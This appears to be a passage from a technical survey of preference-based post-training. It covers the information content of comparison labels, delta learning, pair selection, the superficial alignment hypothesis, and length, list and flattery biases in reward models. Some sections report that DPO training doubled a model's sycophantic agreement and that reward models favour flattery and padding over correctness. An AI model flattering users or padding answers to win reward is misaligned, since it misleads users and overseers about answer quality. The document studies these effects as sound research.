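Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already contained the necessary knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. That would fit the view that post-training selects from what pretraining supplied. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

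These runs used verifiable rewards, and only part of the result applies to comparisons. A label on a pair still carries at most one bit, as a pass-or-fail result does. Features that judges don't care about also still cancel out. If judges like kindness and are indifferent to semicolons, kindness will be more common among the winners, but semicolons won't. However, an exact-match check depends only on the final answer, while a judge may also respond to length, confidence and headings. Some of the limited information in the labels is then about features the developer didn't want, and training will strengthen those features along with the intended ones.

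### What the responses add to the label

The label on a comparison carries at most one bit of information. If the model being trained wrote both responses, the label is all that is new to it. But developers often use responses written by other models. DPO changes the probability of every token in both responses, so the model can also learn things from their text.

In their work on delta learning, Geng and colleagues propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality (the delta) between two responses, even if both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this with the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 on average, and they trained copies of it on responses with only two or three.

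| Training | Bold headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Demonstrations with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Comparisons, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| Comparisons, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| Comparisons, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Demonstrations moved the model towards using three headings. The model learned from comparisons that more headings were better, but not where to stop, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

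The same thing happened with general quality. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, when it averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. The original Tülu 3 recipe used responses from much larger models and had GPT-4o judge them, at a cost of about $10,000. It raised the average to 63.0. Geng and colleagues instead used two small Qwen 2.5 models, and for every prompt treated the 3-billion-parameter model's response as the winner and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as the loser. This raised the average to 63.4. With a pair of small Llama models, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.0 to 81.5 per cent, although the better Llama model scored only 75.7.

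A single rule, "prefer the larger model", set every label in the dataset without a judge looking at any of the pairs, so the labels together contain about as much information as one comparison between the two models. Everything else the model learned came from the text of the responses. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, its labels matched the rule's 80.5 per cent of the time, and training on them gave a score of 62.9, no better than training on the rule's labels.

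The one bit in the rule still matters. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, when it was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. When the labels were reversed, its score fell to 63.2.

Geng and colleagues use a proof about logistic regression, a simple method that sorts inputs into two classes with a weighted sum, to explain why two weak models (the teachers) can help a stronger one (the student). Each model can be drawn as an arrow, and it is accurate if it points nearly the same way as another arrow that represents the truth. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, along the difference between their arrows. Because the better teacher is closer to the truth, this difference points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are weak. The difference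 also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions those errors are almost always at right angles to the student's own, so they do little harm unless training goes on too long.

The proof doesn't cover language models, and not every gap in quality helps. When Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, the student's average benchmark score rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse. Both paired the 72-billion-parameter model with another large model, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training made good responses less likely because slightly better ones existed.

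*Olmo 3* (2025) used delta learning at a larger scale. It reports that further supervised training on reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made the Olmo model worse. Pairing the same text with worse responses and training on the contrast made the text useful again.

In reasoning, even a label that favours the wrong answer may do no harm. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs from a single model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. In one set, the preferred solution had the right answer and the rejected one had a wrong answer. In the other sets, both answers were right, both were wrong, or the wrong answer was preferred. Training on any of these sets raised the score on mathematics tests from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0. Lee and colleagues infer that much of what the student learned was about the quality of the reasoning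 rather than the answer. But the differences are small, and the gain from preferring wrong answers could also come from some general effect of DPO training. Reversed labels did do harm in the work by Geng and colleagues.

### Traits that come along with the text

If a student can learn good traits that nobody labelled, it can learn bad ones the same way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strongly an irrelevant feature predicts the winner when one model writes all the winners and another all the losers. If the feature appears in a share a of the winning model's responses and a share b of the losing model's, then guessing from that feature alone is right with probability

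½ + ½ |a − b|

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 per cent. Bullet points then predict the winner 75 per cent of the time, whatever the quality of the responses. More data doesn't weaken this correlation, because the same two models write every pair.

In their experiments, single-pair data did much worse than it had for Geng and colleagues. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from a dataset with many generating models and a judge. When Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses with one pair of models at a time, the average change over several pairs was −0.1 points. Six other small models showed a similar pattern. Adding more generating models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the small models, since a generating model that tends to use bullet points then doesn't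 always supply the preferred response.

The two sets of results may differ because Geng and colleagues mostly trained larger students. In both, the choice of who writes the responses can matter as much as the choice of who judges them. Preference training can also strengthen an unwanted trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during its DPO stage. The rate was higher after training on the delta-learning pairs alone than after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

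### Which pairs are worth labelling

Because each label carries at most one bit, a developer should avoid pairs whose labels carry much less. A label's entropy is highest when the winner is hard to predict, either because the responses are almost equally good or because the reward model hasn't yet learned which is better. The label is much more informative about which is better in the second case. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that leads by 0.1 points wins only 52.5 per cent of the time, and a label carries about 0.002 bits about which response is better. If the lead is two points, a label can carry 0.47 bits, provided nobody already knew which was better. The best pairs are those on which judges would mostly agree but the reward model can't yet predict the winner.

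This is why studies of pair selection tend to recommend moderate differences in reward. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends them together with wide coverage of the kinds of response that the reward model will score. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the margin, the gap between the true scores of two responses, is one of two quantities that control how quickly a reward model learns. An estimate that is off by half a point still puts two responses in the right order if their true scores are two points apart, but may not if they are 0.1 apart.

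The other is connectivity, which measures how well a dataset's comparisons cover the differences the reward model will later have to judge. A dataset whose paired responses always differ in length but never in accuracy has poor connectivity for judging accuracy, however many pairs it contains. Pairing good responses only with very bad ones, or only with very good ones, also reduced connectivity in their simulations.

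Pukdee and colleagues checked this on four public datasets. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on general instruction-following. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, gave larger margins than SHP (10.8 against 8.8), but SHP's connectivity to the test was more than four times as high. The reward model trained on SHP was right 78 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the one trained on HH-RLHF. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which the test was drawn from, did best at 82 per cent.

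A developer can also use earlier answers to choose each new pair. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judges comparing 100 items with hidden scores. After each round, their method pairs items to make p(1 − p) large, where p is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. This product is a simple stand-in for entropy and is highest when p is one half, so the method favours closely matched items. With fewer than 2,500 comparisons, it recovered the scores about as well as the usual random pairing did with 17,500. The reduction of about 86 per cent is probably optimistic for language models, because their responses vary enormously and a reward model has to judge ones it has never seen. Human judges would also have to wait between rounds.

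Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, avoid the waiting. They start from the fact that generating a response costs much less than having a person judge one. A developer can therefore generate many responses to each prompt and choose in advance which pairs to send out. They prove that after DPO on n comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to

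tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n

Here Σ describes how much the chosen pairs vary in each direction the model could change in, and I describes how much each direction matters to the final responses. The trace, tr, adds up each direction's importance divided by its variation, so the sum is large if the pairs vary little in a direction that matters. A matching lower bound shows that no other way of learning from the same comparisons could do better by more than a constant factor.

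In simulations, choosing pairs to minimise this sum beat random choice, and comparing the model's most likely responses did worst. The method also helped real models. GPT-2 Large reached a better balance between reward and drift from its starting point with only 175 comparisons of film reviews. In a larger test, Han and colleagues selected half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset, and the resulting model won more often than one trained on an arbitrary half.

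Developers can also select pairs by quality. Lee and colleagues had a model rate each solution in a set of 16,500 reasoning pairs, then kept the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps between ratings. Training on those pairs matched or beat training on the full set, and the most reliable rating criterion was whether each step followed from the one before. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that a pair which improves one model can make another worse, so developers have to choose pairs for the particular model they are training.

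## How much information a behaviour needs

Whether a tenth of a bit per label is enough depends on how much a model's behaviour has to change to match what its developer wants. The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that the change is usually small.

### A thousand demonstrations

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues supported their hypothesis by showing that a small amount of later training could achieve a lot. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and they wrote most of the rest themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent, helpful tone.

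Crowd workers then compared the answers of this model, LIMA, with those of the leading products of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

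The 43 per cent includes ties, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57 per cent, and all of these systems are now far behind the state of the art. The paper's smaller experiments are more relevant today. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more data of the same kind did little. LIMA could hold a conversation although its training set contained no dialogues, and adding 30 handwritten ones made it much better. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model conversation from scratch, so it must have had most of the skill already.

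At one bit per token, LIMA's whole training set holds about 94 kilobytes of information, and much of that is incidental wording.

### Where a thousand examples fell short

LIMA's judges read chat answers, where tone and layout matter a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, studied tasks with right answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the GSM8K copy 46.5 per cent. They then had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to the same problems, using the LIMA paper's judging instructions. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24 per cent of the time.

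A developer who collected those labels to teach mathematics would have got a strong and consistent signal in favour of chat manners instead. GPT-4o did better on multi-step trivia questions, where it usually preferred the more accurate model, so the failure isn't universal.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type as the training set grew. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Scores on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions all followed a power law in the number of examples, so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about the same factor. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their experiments used only demonstrations, so they show that later training can keep improving a skill but don't show whether comparisons can do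 so.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of an assistant's behaviour a model can learn through its last layer alone. That layer converts the network's internal summary of the text so far into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything before it in Llama 2 base models, then trained it to imitate Llama 2 Chat, Meta's finished assistant. The trained model still forms the same summary of any given text, and only the scores it computes from that summary can change.

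| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 |
| 7B, last layer retrained | 14.0% | 66% | 0 |
| 7B Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0 |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 |
| 13B, last layer retrained | 22.6% | 55% | 0 |
| 13B Chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0 |

Retraining the last layer removed all the toxicity detected by one test and all the harmful answers detected by a separate safety test. But on average it recovered only 58 per cent of the gain in mathematics and 78 per cent of the gain on TruthfulQA. In one maths problem about a bakery, the retrained model set out its working much as the chat model did and got the three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but it added them up to $894 instead of $694.

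### The shortest program that reaches a score

LIMA's argument is based on the number of examples and Chen and colleagues' on the choice of layer, so the two are hard to compare. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure everything in bits instead.

They define a task T as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring answers. GSM8K, with one point for each correct answer, is a task. Its complexity at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

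C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

A program that solved word problems from scratch would be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program can use a pretrained model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length, then the shortest program that reaches the target has length C(T, δ | θ). This is how much information is still needed to adapt the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small.

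No general method can find the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build their programs using three familiar ways of adapting a model.

A data program contains a few compressed training examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model compresses the examples, so those it predicts well take up little space.

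An adapter program contains a small set of added weights, mostly stored at 16 bits each. The researchers train these weights beforehand on the full dataset, which has 395,000 examples for GSM8K. This training doesn't add to the program's length, because only the finished program counts.

A prompt program puts a few compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, before every question. It does not change the model's weights.

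In general, prompts scored best among the shortest programs, data programs did best at medium lengths, and adapters reached the highest scores with the longest programs.

| Pretrained model and task | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 67.6% (its best) | 5 million bits |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction following | 68.5% (its best) | 25 million bits |
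| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% (its best) | 50 billion bits |

Before adaptation, none of the pretrained models solved more than 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2 per cent with 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. Another six points took roughly 275 times as many bits. LIMA's success is therefore compatible with the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured, since a small amount of information can produce most of a score and the rest can require far more.

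The retraining in the last-layer experiment is shallow in one sense, but it takes a lot of information to describe because the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 contains about 131 million numbers. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same approach with Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were both long and inaccurate.

Olmo3-7B needed five times as many bits to reach its best score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, as it did in mathematics. IFEval checks rules such as writing only in lower case or avoiding commas, so the result doesn't fit the expectation that format takes less information to learn than reasoning. Part of the bit count may come from the method, because an adapter stores its weights at a fixed precision whether or not all the digits matter.

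Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on fully post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. Making the programs longer than about 10,000 bits now brought hardly any improvement. Post-training had put the information into the weights, where a short program could use it. The developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which could explain part of the effect. They had also used a lot of data, about 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3.

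### Selecting a behaviour or adding one

A short program suggests that the model already had most of a skill. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this from ordinary training records. Before the model trains on each example, they note its loss on the correct answer in bits. They add up these losses over all n examples and subtract what the finished model would need for n new ones:

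EDL = (sum of the losses before each update) − n × (final loss on new examples)

The result, the excess description length (EDL), is the amount of information the model took from the data that it can use on new examples. Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both start with a loss of 5 bits and end with a loss of 1. If the first model's loss drops to 1 after two examples, its EDL is 8 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 100, its EDL is about 200 bits. The first model probably had the skill already and needed only a signal that the developer wanted it, while the second was learning something new.

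Donoway and colleagues illustrate the difference with simple cases. The question "What is 2 + 2?" might call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. Learning a task made up of separate pieces of knowledge is more like collecting a set of coupons. If there are 100 pieces and each example shows one at random, seeing them all takes about 520 examples on average.

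*Bits That Count* applies the same measure to real language models. It reports that bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases took only a few bits in a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close as much as half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 per cent of the gap takes thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

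A single comparison can't teach a model as much as a single demonstration, even when the model already has the capability. A demonstration can show any of a huge number of answers, so one demonstration can pick out one rule from a thousand. Doing the same with comparisons would still take only a small number, ten with a perfect judge and more than 80 with a judge who matches the consensus 70 per cent of the time.

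The line between selecting and adding is less clear. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so asking whether it could ever produce a behaviour is useless. They ask instead what it produces within a realistic number of attempts, which they call its accessible support. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use and some only in repeated sampling. Others require a series of unlikely steps, so sampling won't reliably find them. Li and Liu argue that when a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, training on rewards or preferences mainly makes behaviours within the accessible support more common. To go beyond it, a developer has to add something from outside, such as a search procedure, tools or demonstrations that contain new information.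 Li and Liu offer no precise way to measure the boundary, which also depends on how many attempts are allowed.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before this training, the model was right 23.5 per cent of the time when it sampled answers at random, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Picking out an answer that a model already gives about a quarter of the time takes only about two bits of information. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) says it is still in dispute whether training can make new problems solvable, and cites work arguing that prolonged training can do this for some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

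A behaviour that a model can produce still has to appear during training for the model to learn it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learned a new action once it had seen enough groups of attempts in which that action won, and that researchers could calculate the required number before training. Learning from comparisons between a model's own responses presumably has a similar requirement.

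### A rough budget in comparisons

The program lengths can be used to estimate how many comparisons a behaviour might need. A label from a judge who agrees with the consensus 70 per cent of the time carries at most 0.12 bits about it. At that rate, the 4,358 bits for Olmo3-32B correspond to some 36,000 comparisons, which is feasible, since Anthropic's public dataset has more than four times as many. The 25 million bits for Olmo3-7B's best instruction-following score correspond to about 210 million, more than any developer is likely to buy from human judges.

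These figures are only an illustration. The program lengths are upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist, and they include the Python code. The code for an adapter program takes 8,376 bits, so the 4,358-bit program must use either data or a prompt, and the code for those takes 2,832 or 3,704 bits. This leaves about 650 to 1,530 bits for what the program contains about mathematics. Counting only these bits lowers the estimate to about 5,000 to 13,000 comparisons.

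Other considerations raise the estimate. Many labels will carry less than 0.12 bits because they partly repeat earlier ones. Some of the information will concern the wrong property, as it did when GPT-4o judged mathematics by its style. A set of comparisons is also an inefficient way to convey information. The researchers had correct answers to train on, tried many programs and kept the shortest that worked, while a judge can only choose between the two responses it is given.

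*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of question matters. Claude Haiku, a small model, drafted an answer to each problem and then asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions. The ten one-bit answers closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on standard benchmarks, and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Haiku could ask about the step it was unsure of, whereas a preference label always answers the same question, even when the answer to a different one would improve the model's performance more. However, Haiku's weights did not change, so it needed ten new bits for every problem.

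The estimate also leaves out what a model learns from the text of the responses. Lee and colleagues improved a model's reasoning with as few as 1,000 selected pairs. The labels on those pairs carry at most 1,000 bits in total, but each pair also contained two full solutions.

The 36,000 figure has so many sources of error that it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The difference between thousands of comparisons and hundreds of millions is still large enough to be informative, although the larger figure is probably less reliable.

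### A short description away

The calculation suggests that comparisons are generally efficient when the desired behaviour can be specified by a short description, given what the model already does. For example, "Give the answer first, then explain" is enough for a model that has read millions of answers arranged that way. Comparisons can teach this behaviour quickly, provided that some of the model's responses already show it and the judge notices.

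A table of boiling points has no such description. Listing a thousand boiling points, each with a precision of about one part in a thousand, takes roughly 10,000 bits, unless the model can guess some of the values. That is more than twice the length of the program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent on school mathematics. Teaching the table through the 70 per cent judge would take at least 83,000 comparisons. Each comparison would have to be between responses that disagree about a boiling point, and the judge would need the table at hand. A thousand sentences of ordinary text could state the same values.

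The length of the description depends on the model. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a language model trained only on material for American children up to the fifth grade. The model solved 34 per cent of mathematics problems at that level and 6 per cent of problems from later grades. Three kinds of worked examples in its prompt changed its style a great deal, with the average answer ranging from 41 to 374 characters, but none raised its score on the later-grade problems. Larger models can need much less information. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse.

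The amount of information a behaviour needs also shrinks as training goes on. Post-training cut the programs for Olmo3-7B from millions of bits to about 10,000, so comparisons should teach more to a model that has already learned from demonstrations than to one that has only been pretrained. This would be a good reason to train on demonstrations first, as is usual.

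## Style, tone and format

A style can be completely described in a few words, such as "use headings and sound warmer". If comparisons are efficient for teaching behaviours with short descriptions, they should teach style quickly. Many developers believe that comparisons teach style better than they teach anything else.

Preference comparisons should teach style well. Every response has a length, a tone and a layout, so almost any pair can provide evidence about style, whereas evidence about a particular fact, such as the capital of Australia, can come only from pairs on that subject. A judge notices stylistic features at once, without needing to know whether the content is right. The model has also been trained on text in many styles, so two of its answers to one prompt often differ in style even when they contain the same facts.

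*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines how paired responses differ in seven public datasets. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a numerical summary of text into a small number of features that people can name. One dataset, PRISM, contains responses sampled from 21 models at high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Its pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the request. Another, Community Alignment, contains sets of four answers from a single model that was prompted for "diverse values". Those pairs differed more in content, such as luxury or budget recommendations, and their style was fairly constant. Random sampling, the standard way to produce pairs, therefore gives judges responses that differ a lot in style, and a developer who wants labels about something else may have to prompt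 the model for responses that differ in that respect.

### Length

Early RLHF models wrote longer answers after training, which most researchers dismissed as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from this added length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three datasets: WebGPT (questions and answers with human labels), Stack (technical answers ranked by votes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made labels). They then grouped responses from before and after training by length and compared rewards within each group. Any gain that didn't come from length should have appeared as higher rewards after training within these groups.

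| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Almost all of the gain on WebGPT came from longer answers. The Stack model's answers were already close to the length limit, so it had less room to improve by lengthening them.

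Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. Models trained on the formula beat the starting model in 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 on Stack and 64 on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58, 58 and 63. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight samples on WebGPT gave longer answers than the formula did, and those answers won only 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference by discouraging crude padding, such as repetition, so that models reached the target length through more descriptive writing.

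The labels favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models favoured them strongly. When Singhal and colleagues followed the WebGPT reward model through training, its confidence stayed low on most pairs. Judges had preferred the longer response in most of the pairs it predicted with high confidence, and the shorter response in most of the pairs it got wrong with high confidence. Length differs in nearly every pair, so even a weak preference for longer responses adds up to a clear pattern, while a feature such as a correct date matters in only a few pairs.

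### Lists, jargon and flattery

Later reward models also give too much weight to other features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest the same. They had it rewrite the plain versions too, so that both answers in a pair would show the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored them.

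The reward models scored the list version higher 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time. People preferred the lists about as often as the reward models did. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' scores disagreed with the majority of the human judges in more than half of the pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

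All four reward models learned from the same public collection of comparisons. In a sample of that collection, when only one response in a pair used a list, that response won 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. Again, a small imbalance became a large one in the reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1 per cent biased data was enough to introduce a significant format bias.

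Some of the styles that affect rewards are hard to name. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how typical a response was of a particular language model by comparing the probability that model gave it with the probabilities from nine others. Scores from all five reward models tested rose or fell with this measure. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, which corresponds to 1 per cent of the variation in how the rewards rank responses, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16 per cent, for some language models.

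Language models also write as if longer responses were better. For *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues asked eight models to write responses that deserved each score from one to five. On all three tasks, length distinguished the responses written for high scores from those written for low scores more than any other factor did. People who compared summaries cared less about length than about whether a summary kept the intent and formality of the original. The models matched human priorities much better when judging responses than when writing them. The best model's ranking of the factors had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking in judging, but no model exceeded 0.29 in writing.

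### Different judges, different styles

Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raised that chance by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. Reddit users and Chatbot Arena's visitors liked an informal tone, but PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison across datasets. Developers often mix such datasets, and the resulting labels may partly cancel out or teach a style that none of the groups wanted.

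Preferring a response for its style can be reasonable. In the Manning edition of his book, Lambert argues that style has lasting value to people and is inseparable from the information it conveys. He attributes the high scores of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models on Chatbot Arena to their more entertaining personality, which he considers a benefit to users.

### Attempts to remove a bias

Developers want to remove padding but have found it hard to do cleanly. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training pairs so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF, and they beat those of the ordinary RLHF model 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation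 of 0.62 with length.

Several newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging about 170 words, and had a model pad them to about 480. They then tested whether reward models scored each version above a wrong solution. An older reward model did better when the correct solution was padded. Several recent ones, whose developers had chosen training data to discourage padding, did worse, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

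Other fixes have partly worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had too much of an unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Most of the drop was for jargon and vagueness, and disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's activations that distinguishes padded answers from concise ones, and removed it. In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method could not reduce the reward for flattery without also reducing the reward for agreeing with users who were right.

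Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using reinforcement learning with a penalty for every token.

| | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |

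Reinforcement learning without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. A likely reason is that cautious phrases add length and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so dropping the phrases raises the reward in two ways. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change with the penalty, so a developer who tested only length and multiple-choice questions would have considered it a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved to another feature. The developer has to train or select with the corrected reward and then measure other features of the output. None of the 30 published papers they surveyed reported enough of these measurements to rule out that the bias had moved.

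### Separating style from substance in evaluation

Style also affects the leaderboards that rank models by comparisons. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

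A style control estimates how much of a model's success comes from style and subtracts it. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, giving each language model one score, r. Its style control adds a term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ · d)

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as in length, and γ measures how much voters like that feature. A regression estimates γ and the models' scores together from all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B 62 per cent of the time, which would normally mean a lead of half a point. If A's answers are longer by enough to make γ · d equal 0.5, the regression attributes the whole lead to length and gives the models equal scores. The regression can separate the effect of length from the difference in scores because the length of a model's answers varies from vote to vote.

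*Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, reports that controlling for length and Markdown changed the ranking. According to Arena, as the site is now called, length was the dominant factor and the effects of Markdown were second-order. This seems to conflict with the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown. The results may differ because Arena's regression also accounts for which models wrote the answers. If better models use more Markdown, some of the effect of their quality will appear as an effect of formatting in an analysis that doesn't account for the models.

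AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, fits a similar regression to estimate how often a model would win if the answers were equally long. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. It also made the benchmark much harder to exploit by writing more. However, Chatbot Arena had no style control at the time, so the higher figure means closer agreement with human voters, who have stylistic tastes of their own. The adjusted score also still responds to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's score between 23 and 29 per cent by changing only the requested length.

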